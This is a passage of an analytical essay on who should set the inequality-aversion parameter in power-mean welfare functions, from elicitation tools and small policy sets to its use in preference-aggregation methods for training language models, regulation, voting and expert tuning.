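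The slider's figure may partly reflect the tool's design rather than participants' informed views. Unlike the debate, the slider produced a substantial new minority who gave no priority to the poorest fifth. It started at the end of the scale where the poorest fifth gain 8 years, and answers near that end count as favouring the rich, so some participants may not have moved it far enough. Cookson and colleagues acknowledge that such tools can introduce biases as well as remove them. They published the slider and the video so that others could judge whether these were education or propaganda.

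Since no single description is neutral, a planner should show several together and let people revise their answers. Someone might say that nobody should lose more than a tenth of their income for another person's sake, and also that we should never take more than 4 units from one person to give 1 to someone half as well off. The first answer requires an η of at least 7.6, which would allow taking about 190 units to give 1. The second requires an η of at most 2, which would let a person lose half their income. After seeing both consequences, this person can change one of the answers or conclude that a power mean does not fit their views.

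Several descriptions can expose such a conflict but don't determine which answer should change. They don't help if people can't tell what "twice as well off" means on the scale in use, or if Ruth and Tess understand every description perfectly and still want different values. Somebody also has to decide which descriptions to show, and in what order.

### Small sets of policies

A planner can also show people a few policies that together cover all the parameter values, instead of asking them for a value. Kim and colleagues give a method for power means with any p up to 1. The planner first chooses a target, such as 90 per cent of the best possible score. The method then works upwards from low values of p, which give the most weight to the worst-off.

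1. It starts at p = −ln N / ln(1/target), where N is the number of people or groups. For three people and a target of 90 per cent, this is about −10.4. The program finds the policy with the best score there. At this p, the power mean is at most 1/0.9 times the minimum, so the policy also meets the target for every lower p, including maximin.
2. It looks for a range of higher values over which the same policy still meets the target. Scores never fall as p rises. If the policy's score at the bottom of a range is at least 90 per cent of the best possible score at the top, the policy meets the target everywhere in between. If the range is too wide to pass this test, the program checks the midpoint, keeps one half and tries again.
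3. It finds the best policy at the top of that range, adds it to the set and repeats the search. It stops when the range reaches p = 1.

Kim and colleagues prove that for every p up to 1, the resulting set contains a policy that meets the target. This assumes that all rewards are positive and that the program can find the best policy at each p it tries. They also prove a limit on the size of the set. Each new policy, except perhaps the last, comes at a point where the best score is higher by a factor of at least 1/√target, and the total rise in the best score can't exceed a factor equal to the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. If that ratio is 10 and the target is 90 per cent, the limit is about 45 policies. In the tests, no set had more than ten policies.

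| Policies in the set | Disaster relief | Maternal health | Simulated taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | – |

Each figure is the lowest share of the best score that a set of policies achieved at any tested p. The disaster simulation distributed aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods that differed in income, density and distance from infrastructure. A set of four policies reached 0.998. Four policies best for randomly chosen values of p averaged 0.888, and four picked at random averaged 0.609. The maternal-health figures come from the ARMMAN test described earlier. In the taxi simulation, a set of eight scored lower than a set of three (0.87 against 0.97), probably because training involves chance.

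"Best" here means the best of the available policies. There were 10,000 in the disaster test and 200 in the maternal-health test. If none of them served a particular group well, no set drawn from them would either.

The search can take a lot of computation. Finding the four disaster policies meant solving the problem 43 times. Kim and colleagues also offer a method that takes less computation and uses a fixed number of attempts. It starts with one low value of p and p = 1, then repeatedly tries the middle of whichever gap the existing policies seem to cover worst. With four attempts, it reached 0.921 in the disaster test.

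A small set can still leave out the option that people would choose. For Ruth, Sam and Tess, with a target of 80 per cent, the main method starts with option C. C meets the target up to a p of about 0.26, so the method then adds A, which meets it at all higher values. At every p, the better of A and C achieves at least 91 per cent of the best score, which exceeds the planner's target. But people never see B, the compromise that ranks first for every η from 0.79 to 2.55. Raising the target to 85 per cent adds B to the set. A planner who shows people a small set should therefore check whether a slightly stricter target would add an option with a very different distribution.

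*Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) extends the idea to any family of functions that moves steadily from the sum of people's burdens to the largest burden. The number of plans needed to come within a fraction ε of the best score grows only in proportion to (log N)/ε, where N is the number of burdens. Here ε sets the accuracy and is unrelated to inequality aversion. The bound holds because the sum of N burdens is at most N times the largest one, which limits how much the best score can change across the family.

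Gupta and colleagues apply this to pharmacies, where profitable branches could subsidise branches in areas with no pharmacy nearby. They argue that a small set of plans lets decision-makers focus on where the pharmacies would go instead of debating p. This is an advantage because residents can judge locations in their own neighbourhoods more easily than they can judge the value of an exponent. The online map also shows who lacks access now. In Mississippi, majority-Black areas make up 35 per cent of all areas but 61 per cent of "medical deserts". Still, anyone who picks a plan from the set is choosing between the same trade-offs that p represents, and will have to choose again for the next set.

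### Whether explanations help people understand

Kim and colleagues tested their sets only on computers, so their results don't show that decision-makers understand the choice any better. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 271 people to test how well they understood aggregation rules. Participants saw ratings of ten restaurants by five friends, one of whom disagreed with the rest, and a recommendation for the group. For some participants the recommendation maximised the sum of the ratings, for others the lowest rating, and for others the number of ratings above 3. Some got no explanation, some a sentence, and some a sentence and a chart.

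After six practice rounds, participants answered 72 per cent of the test questions correctly on average. Neither a sentence of explanation nor a chart made a significant difference to their answers or to how well they thought they understood the rule. In the hardest questions, participants had to identify which change would alter the recommendation. They got 52 per cent of these right with no explanation, 54 per cent with a sentence and 53 per cent with a chart. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to explain η, because switch points require the same kind of reasoning.

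The explanations may have been at fault. The explanation for the lowest-rating rule (maximin) was that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant. That doesn't state the rule, and it could be false if every restaurant had at least one low rating. The rule mattered more than the explanation. People whose group used the lowest rating answered more questions correctly than those whose group used the number of ratings above 3, so maximin is at least not hard to follow.

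Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned enough from the ratings and earlier recommendations, which everyone saw. If so, a planner might explain η better by showing who would get what in half a dozen past decisions than by describing a formula. But the study's participants only had to follow a fixed rule for choosing imaginary restaurants. A closer test would give some people a value of η, others a table of translations and others a small set of policies, then ask each group who would lose if η went up.

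## Who sets the parameter, and who could

Researchers have recently designed methods for training language models on the preferences of people who disagree, and they have usually chosen the parameter themselves. Some gave reasons for the value they chose and some tried several, but others simply picked one.

### What published systems do

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a program learns to predict their judgements as a numerical reward, and training pushes the model towards answers with high rewards. When groups disagree, someone has to decide how to combine their rewards. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes a 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF, which learned a separate reward for each group and trained at each step on the group with the lowest reward. This is the maximin rule, which has no smoothing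 parameter to set. In the same year, Park and colleagues combined rewards by log-sum-exp and tried five settings of its parameter by hand, from the minimum through the average to the maximum.

*GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines only two scores, one for the user's welfare and one for the model's. The user's score depends on the quality of the answer, its length and the delay caused by long reasoning. The model's score also covers quality and length, but 40 per cent of it is for following a prescribed reasoning format and analysing the choice correctly, so in effect it measures what the developers want.

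Zhu and colleagues set out the whole power-mean family, with ρ as the exponent, and adopt ρ = 0, the geometric mean. They want a function that treats the two sides alike, rises when either gains, and falls to zero when either has zero. These conditions exclude every ρ above 0, but every negative ρ also meets them, including the harmonic mean (ρ = −1). They also argue that gains to the better-off side should count for less, which is true of every ρ below 1. Their argument therefore supports any ρ of 0 or below, and they chose the highest value in that range.

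Their training prompt uses a different rule: it tells the model to estimate payoffs for both sides and choose the strategy with the largest sum. A strategy with payoffs of 1 and 5 has a larger sum than one with 2.5 and 2.5 (6 against 5), but a smaller geometric mean (2.24 against 2.5). The prompt also allows negative payoffs, for which the geometric mean doesn't work. Criticism of the choice of ρ = 0 would therefore address only part of the system.

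Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, train models for several objectives, such as harmlessness and humour, and for several groups that weigh those objectives differently. Each group has its own exponent p for combining the objectives, and another exponent, q, combines the groups' shortfalls. A low p protects the worst-served objective, while a high q protects the worst-served group. Their experiments use p = 0.5, for which they give no reason, and p = −∞, which allows a comparison with MaxMin-RLHF. They propose estimating the weights on the objectives from what people mention when comparing two answers, but they set p themselves and suggest learning it as future work.

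Srewa and colleagues wanted a method that adjusts itself during training. In APPA, each group scores the model's answers from 0 to 1, and a running average h of a group's past scores determines its weight:

weight = e^(−h/T) / (sum of e^(−h/T) over all groups)

with T = 0.1. These are the soft-min weights with t = 1/T = 10. The weights adapt as the scores change, but the judgement behind them stays fixed. A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's always gets about 2.7 times as much weight, and a group 0.2 lower gets 7.4 times as much.

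A second constant can switch this priority off. APPA measures how even the groups' scores are on an index from 0 to 1 and uses a plain average whenever the index reaches 0.99. If two groups scored 0.72 and 0.88 on every question, the index would be just above 0.99 and both groups would get equal weight, whereas the adaptive formula would have given the first group five times the weight of the second. Srewa and colleagues say that 0.99 keeps the adaptive weights active for most of the training. They used the same constants, including T, in every experiment and left a fuller search of possible values to later work. They did compare their method with the average and the minimum.

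Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply a power mean at an earlier stage, when developers collect feedback. Human labels are expensive, so developers often ask people about some comparisons and let an AI system predict the rest. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues define a person's utility u as the accuracy of the labels that represent that person. Their method, WAPA, spends a limited budget of human labels so as to maximise the sum over everyone of

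w × (u + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

where w is a weight that developers can increase for a target group. One of their two main settings is ρ = 1 with equal weights. The other is ρ = −5 with double weight for the target group. They describe the second as sensitive to inequality, but their main text doesn't explain why they chose −5 or why they added 0.5, which weakens the priority. They do report results for other values.

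### When the value matters

An exponent of −5 means η = 6, which would permit taking 64 units from one person to give 1 unit to someone half as well off. Yet when Ding and colleagues moved ρ from 1 to −5 with equal weights, the utility of the worst-served tenth rose by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. They also trained models on the resulting labels and tested how well the models predicted the preferences of people in the training data. Across four combinations of ρ and group weight, each measure varied by at most 0.13 points. Using WAPA instead of choosing labels at random gained at least 0.37 points, so how the labels were chosen mattered more than the parameter.

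The reason is that the simulated profiles in this experiment had similar utilities to begin with. In the African collection, average utility was 0.819 before anyone supplied human labels, and the worst-served tenth averaged 0.771. After adding 0.5 to both, η = 6 makes a gain to a profile in the worst-served tenth count only about a quarter more than a gain to an average one. For it to count twice as much, η would have to be about 19.

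Doubling the target group's weight had a far larger effect. With ρ = 1, it raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points and gave a tenth of the people more than a third of the budget. It also widened the gaps between people's utilities, so changing ρ had more effect. With the doubled weight, moving ρ from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-served tenth by 1.16 to 1.54 points and reduced the target group's gain.

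APPA's experiments show that other things can drown out the parameter. The models had to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions.

| Model and task | Trained on the average: mean score, lowest group | Trained on the minimum: mean score, lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, predicting shares of answers | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 |
| Qwen, predicting shares of answers | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 |
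| Llama, ranking answers | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 |

With Gemma, the two rules were almost equivalent, and the worst-off group did slightly better under the average. With Qwen, training on the minimum was better by both measures, so the difference comes from how well the training worked rather than from a trade-off between groups. Only the Llama row shows the expected trade-off, where training on the minimum helps the lowest group a little and hurts the others more.

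The parameter's value matters a great deal when people's levels are far apart and helping some leaves others worse off, as in the choice between options A, B and C. It matters most near a switch point. A developer can test whether it matters by running the program at two very different values and comparing what each person or group gets. Comparing summary figures is not enough, because they can stay the same while individual results change. Ding and colleagues, for example, reselect the worst-served tenth for each method, so the figure for that tenth could hold steady even if different people now make it up.

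### Developers, clients and regulators

Developers usually set the parameter, which has advantages because they know what the numbers measure and can see what a change does. But Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object that a small number of people make decisions with broad effects on society. They argue that everyone affected, including the general public, should have a say in training objectives and other stages of development.

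Developers may also have a stake in the outcome. Zhu and colleagues show how a company can steer its model after training by editing the payoffs. If customers pay for each piece of text, the company subtracts that cost from the user's payoff, and in one example the model switches from asking a clarifying question to answering directly. If customers pay a flat fee, the company subtracts the cost from the model's payoff instead. This makes such trade-offs explicit, as Zhu and colleagues intend, but it also lets the company set the terms of a trade-off in which it has a stake.

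Users are the right people to choose some parameters. Someone who wants a chatbot to balance harmlessness and humour in a certain way can reasonably set Xiong and Singh's p for their own use, because they get the result. Inequality aversion between people is different because the choice also affects others. If Sam could set η, Sam would do best with a value below 0.79, which gives Sam 10 and Ruth 2. A hospital that buys an allocation system is better placed to choose than Sam, since it is responsible for all its patients. But it also has a budget to protect, and patients may not know that the setting exists.

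A regulator could publish a value for everyone to use, as the British government does for income weights. That would make decisions more consistent and easier to challenge. But the regulator would need a separate value for each kind of outcome.

Regulators could instead limit the harm a model may do to any person or group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise the sum of people's utilities within such limits. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome. One list of numbers can then summarise a model's whole effect on people's welfare, and a limit on anyone's loss becomes a linear constraint.

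In the running example, requiring everyone to get at least 3 excludes A, and B then has the largest total. A minimum of 4.5 leaves only C. Raising the minimum as far as possible gives maximin, which Wojtowicz and colleagues treat as a special case.

A minimum is easier to discuss than an exponent, and a court could check whether anyone had fallen below it. But the rule gives no priority to someone just above the line, and it needs a baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a model that chooses between two options at random, so a person counts as harmed only if they do worse than under a coin toss. A regulator might prefer to compare people's outcomes with what they have now, which could lead to quite different limits.

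### Learning the value from past decisions

An official who has made many decisions may have used a fairly consistent η without naming it. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how to infer it from those decisions. If an official chose B over A, η must be above 0.79, and if they also chose B over C, it must be below 2.55. Further choices narrow the range. The paper is concerned with cases such as the decisions American health officials made about schools, masks and lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic.

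If we know how much weight the official gives each person, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. Going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles it. The number grows because two options can swap places more often as p changes when they affect more people. If the weights are unknown, the program has to learn one for every person, and the number of comparisons grows slightly faster than the population. If the official picks the wrong option 10 per cent of the time, the program needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons, and at 40 per cent it needs 25 times as many.

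Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with realistic utilities for 18 people connected with an American food charity, including donors, volunteers and staff. However, they generated the decisions themselves from values of p they had chosen. The test therefore shows that the method can recover p when decisions are based on a stable value, but not whether anyone at the charity has one.

Real decisions are also harder to interpret. Suppose an official chose A over B. If the official counts everyone equally, η is below 0.79. But an official with η = 1 who counts Ruth half as much as Sam or Tess would also choose A. Someone who inferred only η would mistake a bias against Ruth for a general tolerance of inequality. Both interpretations assume that we know the utilities and that the official was free to choose either option.

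Pardeshi and colleagues suggest using the method to understand a decision-maker's priorities and to imitate successful decision-makers. The first use is more convincing. If the inferred weights show that an agency gives less weight to people in one district, those people have evidence for a complaint. But a program that imitates the agency would apply the same weights to every future decision.

They acknowledge that imitation raises ethical questions if the model is wrong, and argue that power means reduce this risk because they follow from reasonable axioms. But the better a model fits past decisions, the more faithfully it reproduces any injustice in them. In one simulation, the decisions were generated with p = 2.72, which favours people who already have more, and the estimates moved closer to that value as the data improved. The method cannot detect that this is a bad value to copy.

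### Putting it to a vote

If Ruth, Sam and Tess each vote for the option best for themselves, Sam and Tess choose A and Ruth chooses C. Option A wins two votes to one, and Ruth stays at 2. Voting on η instead gives the same result, because Sam and Tess will both want a value below 0.79.

Other voting rules can give a different answer. *Optimal Voting* works out how many points a first, second or third choice should earn to elect the option with the highest expected power mean. These points depend on p. With three options, many voters and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second choice should earn half as much as a first choice when p = 1, and two-thirds as much when p = 0. For maximin, it should earn as much as a first choice, which amounts to voting against one's least favourite option.

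All three voters rank B second, and two rank A first. If first place earns one point and second place earns half a point, A beats B by 2 points to 1.5. If second place earns two-thirds of a point, they tie, and if it earns a full point, B wins by 3 to 2. Whoever picks the voting rule therefore favors some values of p over others.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also study a lottery in which one person, drawn at random, decides for everyone. Nobody can gain by lying, and if everyone has the same preferences, the outcome matches them. Here the lottery gives A two chances in three and C one, so Ruth gets 3 on average. That is better for her than majority rule, but worse than getting B for certain.

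Organisers could hold the vote before anyone knows who will be in which position. This would not necessarily change the result, since voters with an equal chance of each position, like Harsanyi's observer, can expect the most from A. Only voters who dislike risk, or who care about the worst-off for other reasons, would vote for B or C. Voting early helps if people change places from one decision to the next, because everyone then has a reason to think about being in Ruth's position. If the same minority always comes last, the majority will know when it votes that it won't be in her position.

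Asking people to vote on what they consider fair might help more. Bachmann and colleagues expect this to require discussion, because most people affected by an AI system are not experts. They suggest that advocacy groups or public bodies could also represent people. In their view, the public should have a say at every stage, from deciding whether to build a system to choosing its data and objectives. This broader say matters for η because developers can cancel the effect of a vote for a higher value by redefining the utilities or adding a larger constant to them.

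### The median and the regress

Suppose people do state the values they consider fair, and Sam says 0.5, Tess 1.5 and Ruth 3. One proposal is to use the median, 1.5, which selects B. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that the median beats every other value in a majority vote if each voter has one ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it on either side.

The median has other advantages. If the group used the mean, Ruth could claim to want 30, which would raise the mean from 1.67 to 10.7 and lead the group to select C. The median would stay at 1.5. The group would also get the same result from the median of η as from the median of the trade-offs that η implies, at least when the number of people is odd.

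Black's condition can fail. Sam might consider both the sum and priority for the worst-off principled, but not a compromise between them, and so rank A first, C second and B last. If Tess ranks them B, A, C and Ruth ranks them C, B, A, then B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by two votes to one, so no value of η beats all the others. Some people also have views that fit no value of η. The median also ignores how much each person has at stake.

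Taking the median also raises the original question again. The median minimises the total distance from everyone's answers, the mean minimises the total squared distance, and the midpoint between the highest and lowest answers minimises the largest distance. Each rule minimises a power mean of the distances, with exponents of 1, 2 and infinity respectively. People deciding how to balance the sum against the worst-off therefore also have to decide how to balance the total disagreement against the largest disagreement.

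| Values of η that three people state | Median | Mean | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5, 3 | 1.5, option B | 1.67, option B | 1.75, option B |
| 0, 0, 4 | 0, option A | 1.33, option B | 2, option B |
| 0, 3, 3 | 3, option C | 2, option B | 1.5, option B |

The same regress arises when a group decides whose views should count for more. Bachmann and colleagues say that such questions should be decided democratically, for instance by a council that deliberates with expert advice, so that technical arguments cannot override the public. But the council also needs a rule for reaching decisions.

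This regress is a real problem, but it applies to every group decision, including the adoption of a constitution, and groups still make decisions. In practice, the regress stops at a procedure that enough people accept. People who disagree about η may still agree that a particular council or a majority vote should set it. That agreement gives them a reason to accept the result, even if it does not prove the result just.

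The regress can also be harmless. In the first row of the table, all three rules select B, so the group doesn't need to choose between them. In the other two rows, the choice matters. A council could check whether the rules agree before spending time on procedure.

### When a planner is unsure

A planner who decides alone can have a similar problem. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that η should be 0.5 and a 40 per cent chance that it should be 3. A planner who uses the more likely value will choose A. The planner could instead average each option's equally distributed equivalents under the two values, weighted by probability. The averages are 5.65 for A, 6.34 for B and 5.92 for C, so the planner would choose B.

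Averaging the α-fairness scores instead selects A again. At η = 0.5 these scores run from 14.7 to 16.1, while at η = 3 they are all within 0.1 of each other, so η = 3 has almost no influence on the average. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face the same difficulty when they compare theories that measure value on different scales. The equally distributed equivalent is the more natural choice because it keeps everything in units of utility, but using it assumes that a unit matters equally under both values of η, which neither value implies.

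The planner could also look for an option that does reasonably well at every plausible value. For η between 0.5 and 3, option B achieves at least 94 per cent of the best score, while C can fall to 83 per cent and A to 57 per cent. This is a good argument for B, although it applies maximin to moral views instead of to people. It also depends on someone's decision about which values are plausible. If a decision is easy to reverse, the planner might do better to choose a provisional value, publish the range and set a date for review.

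### Leaving it to experts

The case for letting experts set the parameter is that they understand how it works. They are more likely than other people to notice that a formula has lost its minus sign, or that a value borrowed from studies of income is absurd on the scale in use. They can also try many values and compare the results. If they publish their choice, others can criticise it. Ding and colleagues, for example, reported what their parameters did for the average person, the worst-served tenth and the target group. They also released their code, so a critic who dislikes ρ = −5 can try another value.

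But knowing what η does is different from knowing what it should be. An engineer may be best placed to explain that a higher value would help Ruth by 2 units and leave Sam 3 units worse off, but has no special authority to decide whether that is fair. Experts may also have similar backgrounds and share assumptions that other people would question. If most of the debate is about convergence and accuracy, people without technical training may find it hard to object. Bachmann and colleagues want a council to prevent this.

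Publishing the value does not by itself give anyone the power to change it. To contest it, Ruth would have to know that the system exists, understand what the setting does and find someone with the authority to reconsider it. The published value also has to be the one in use. In GTAlign, the formula uses the geometric mean, but the model is prompted to maximise the sum.

Expert tuning therefore seems legitimate when the experts explain who gains and loses, show how other parameter values would have changed the results, and answer to somebody who can overrule them. A lower standard is reasonable for research prototypes, since nobody's treatment depends on them yet. A system that allocates medical care or credit should meet the full standard, especially if the same people would keep losing under the parameter value the experts chose.
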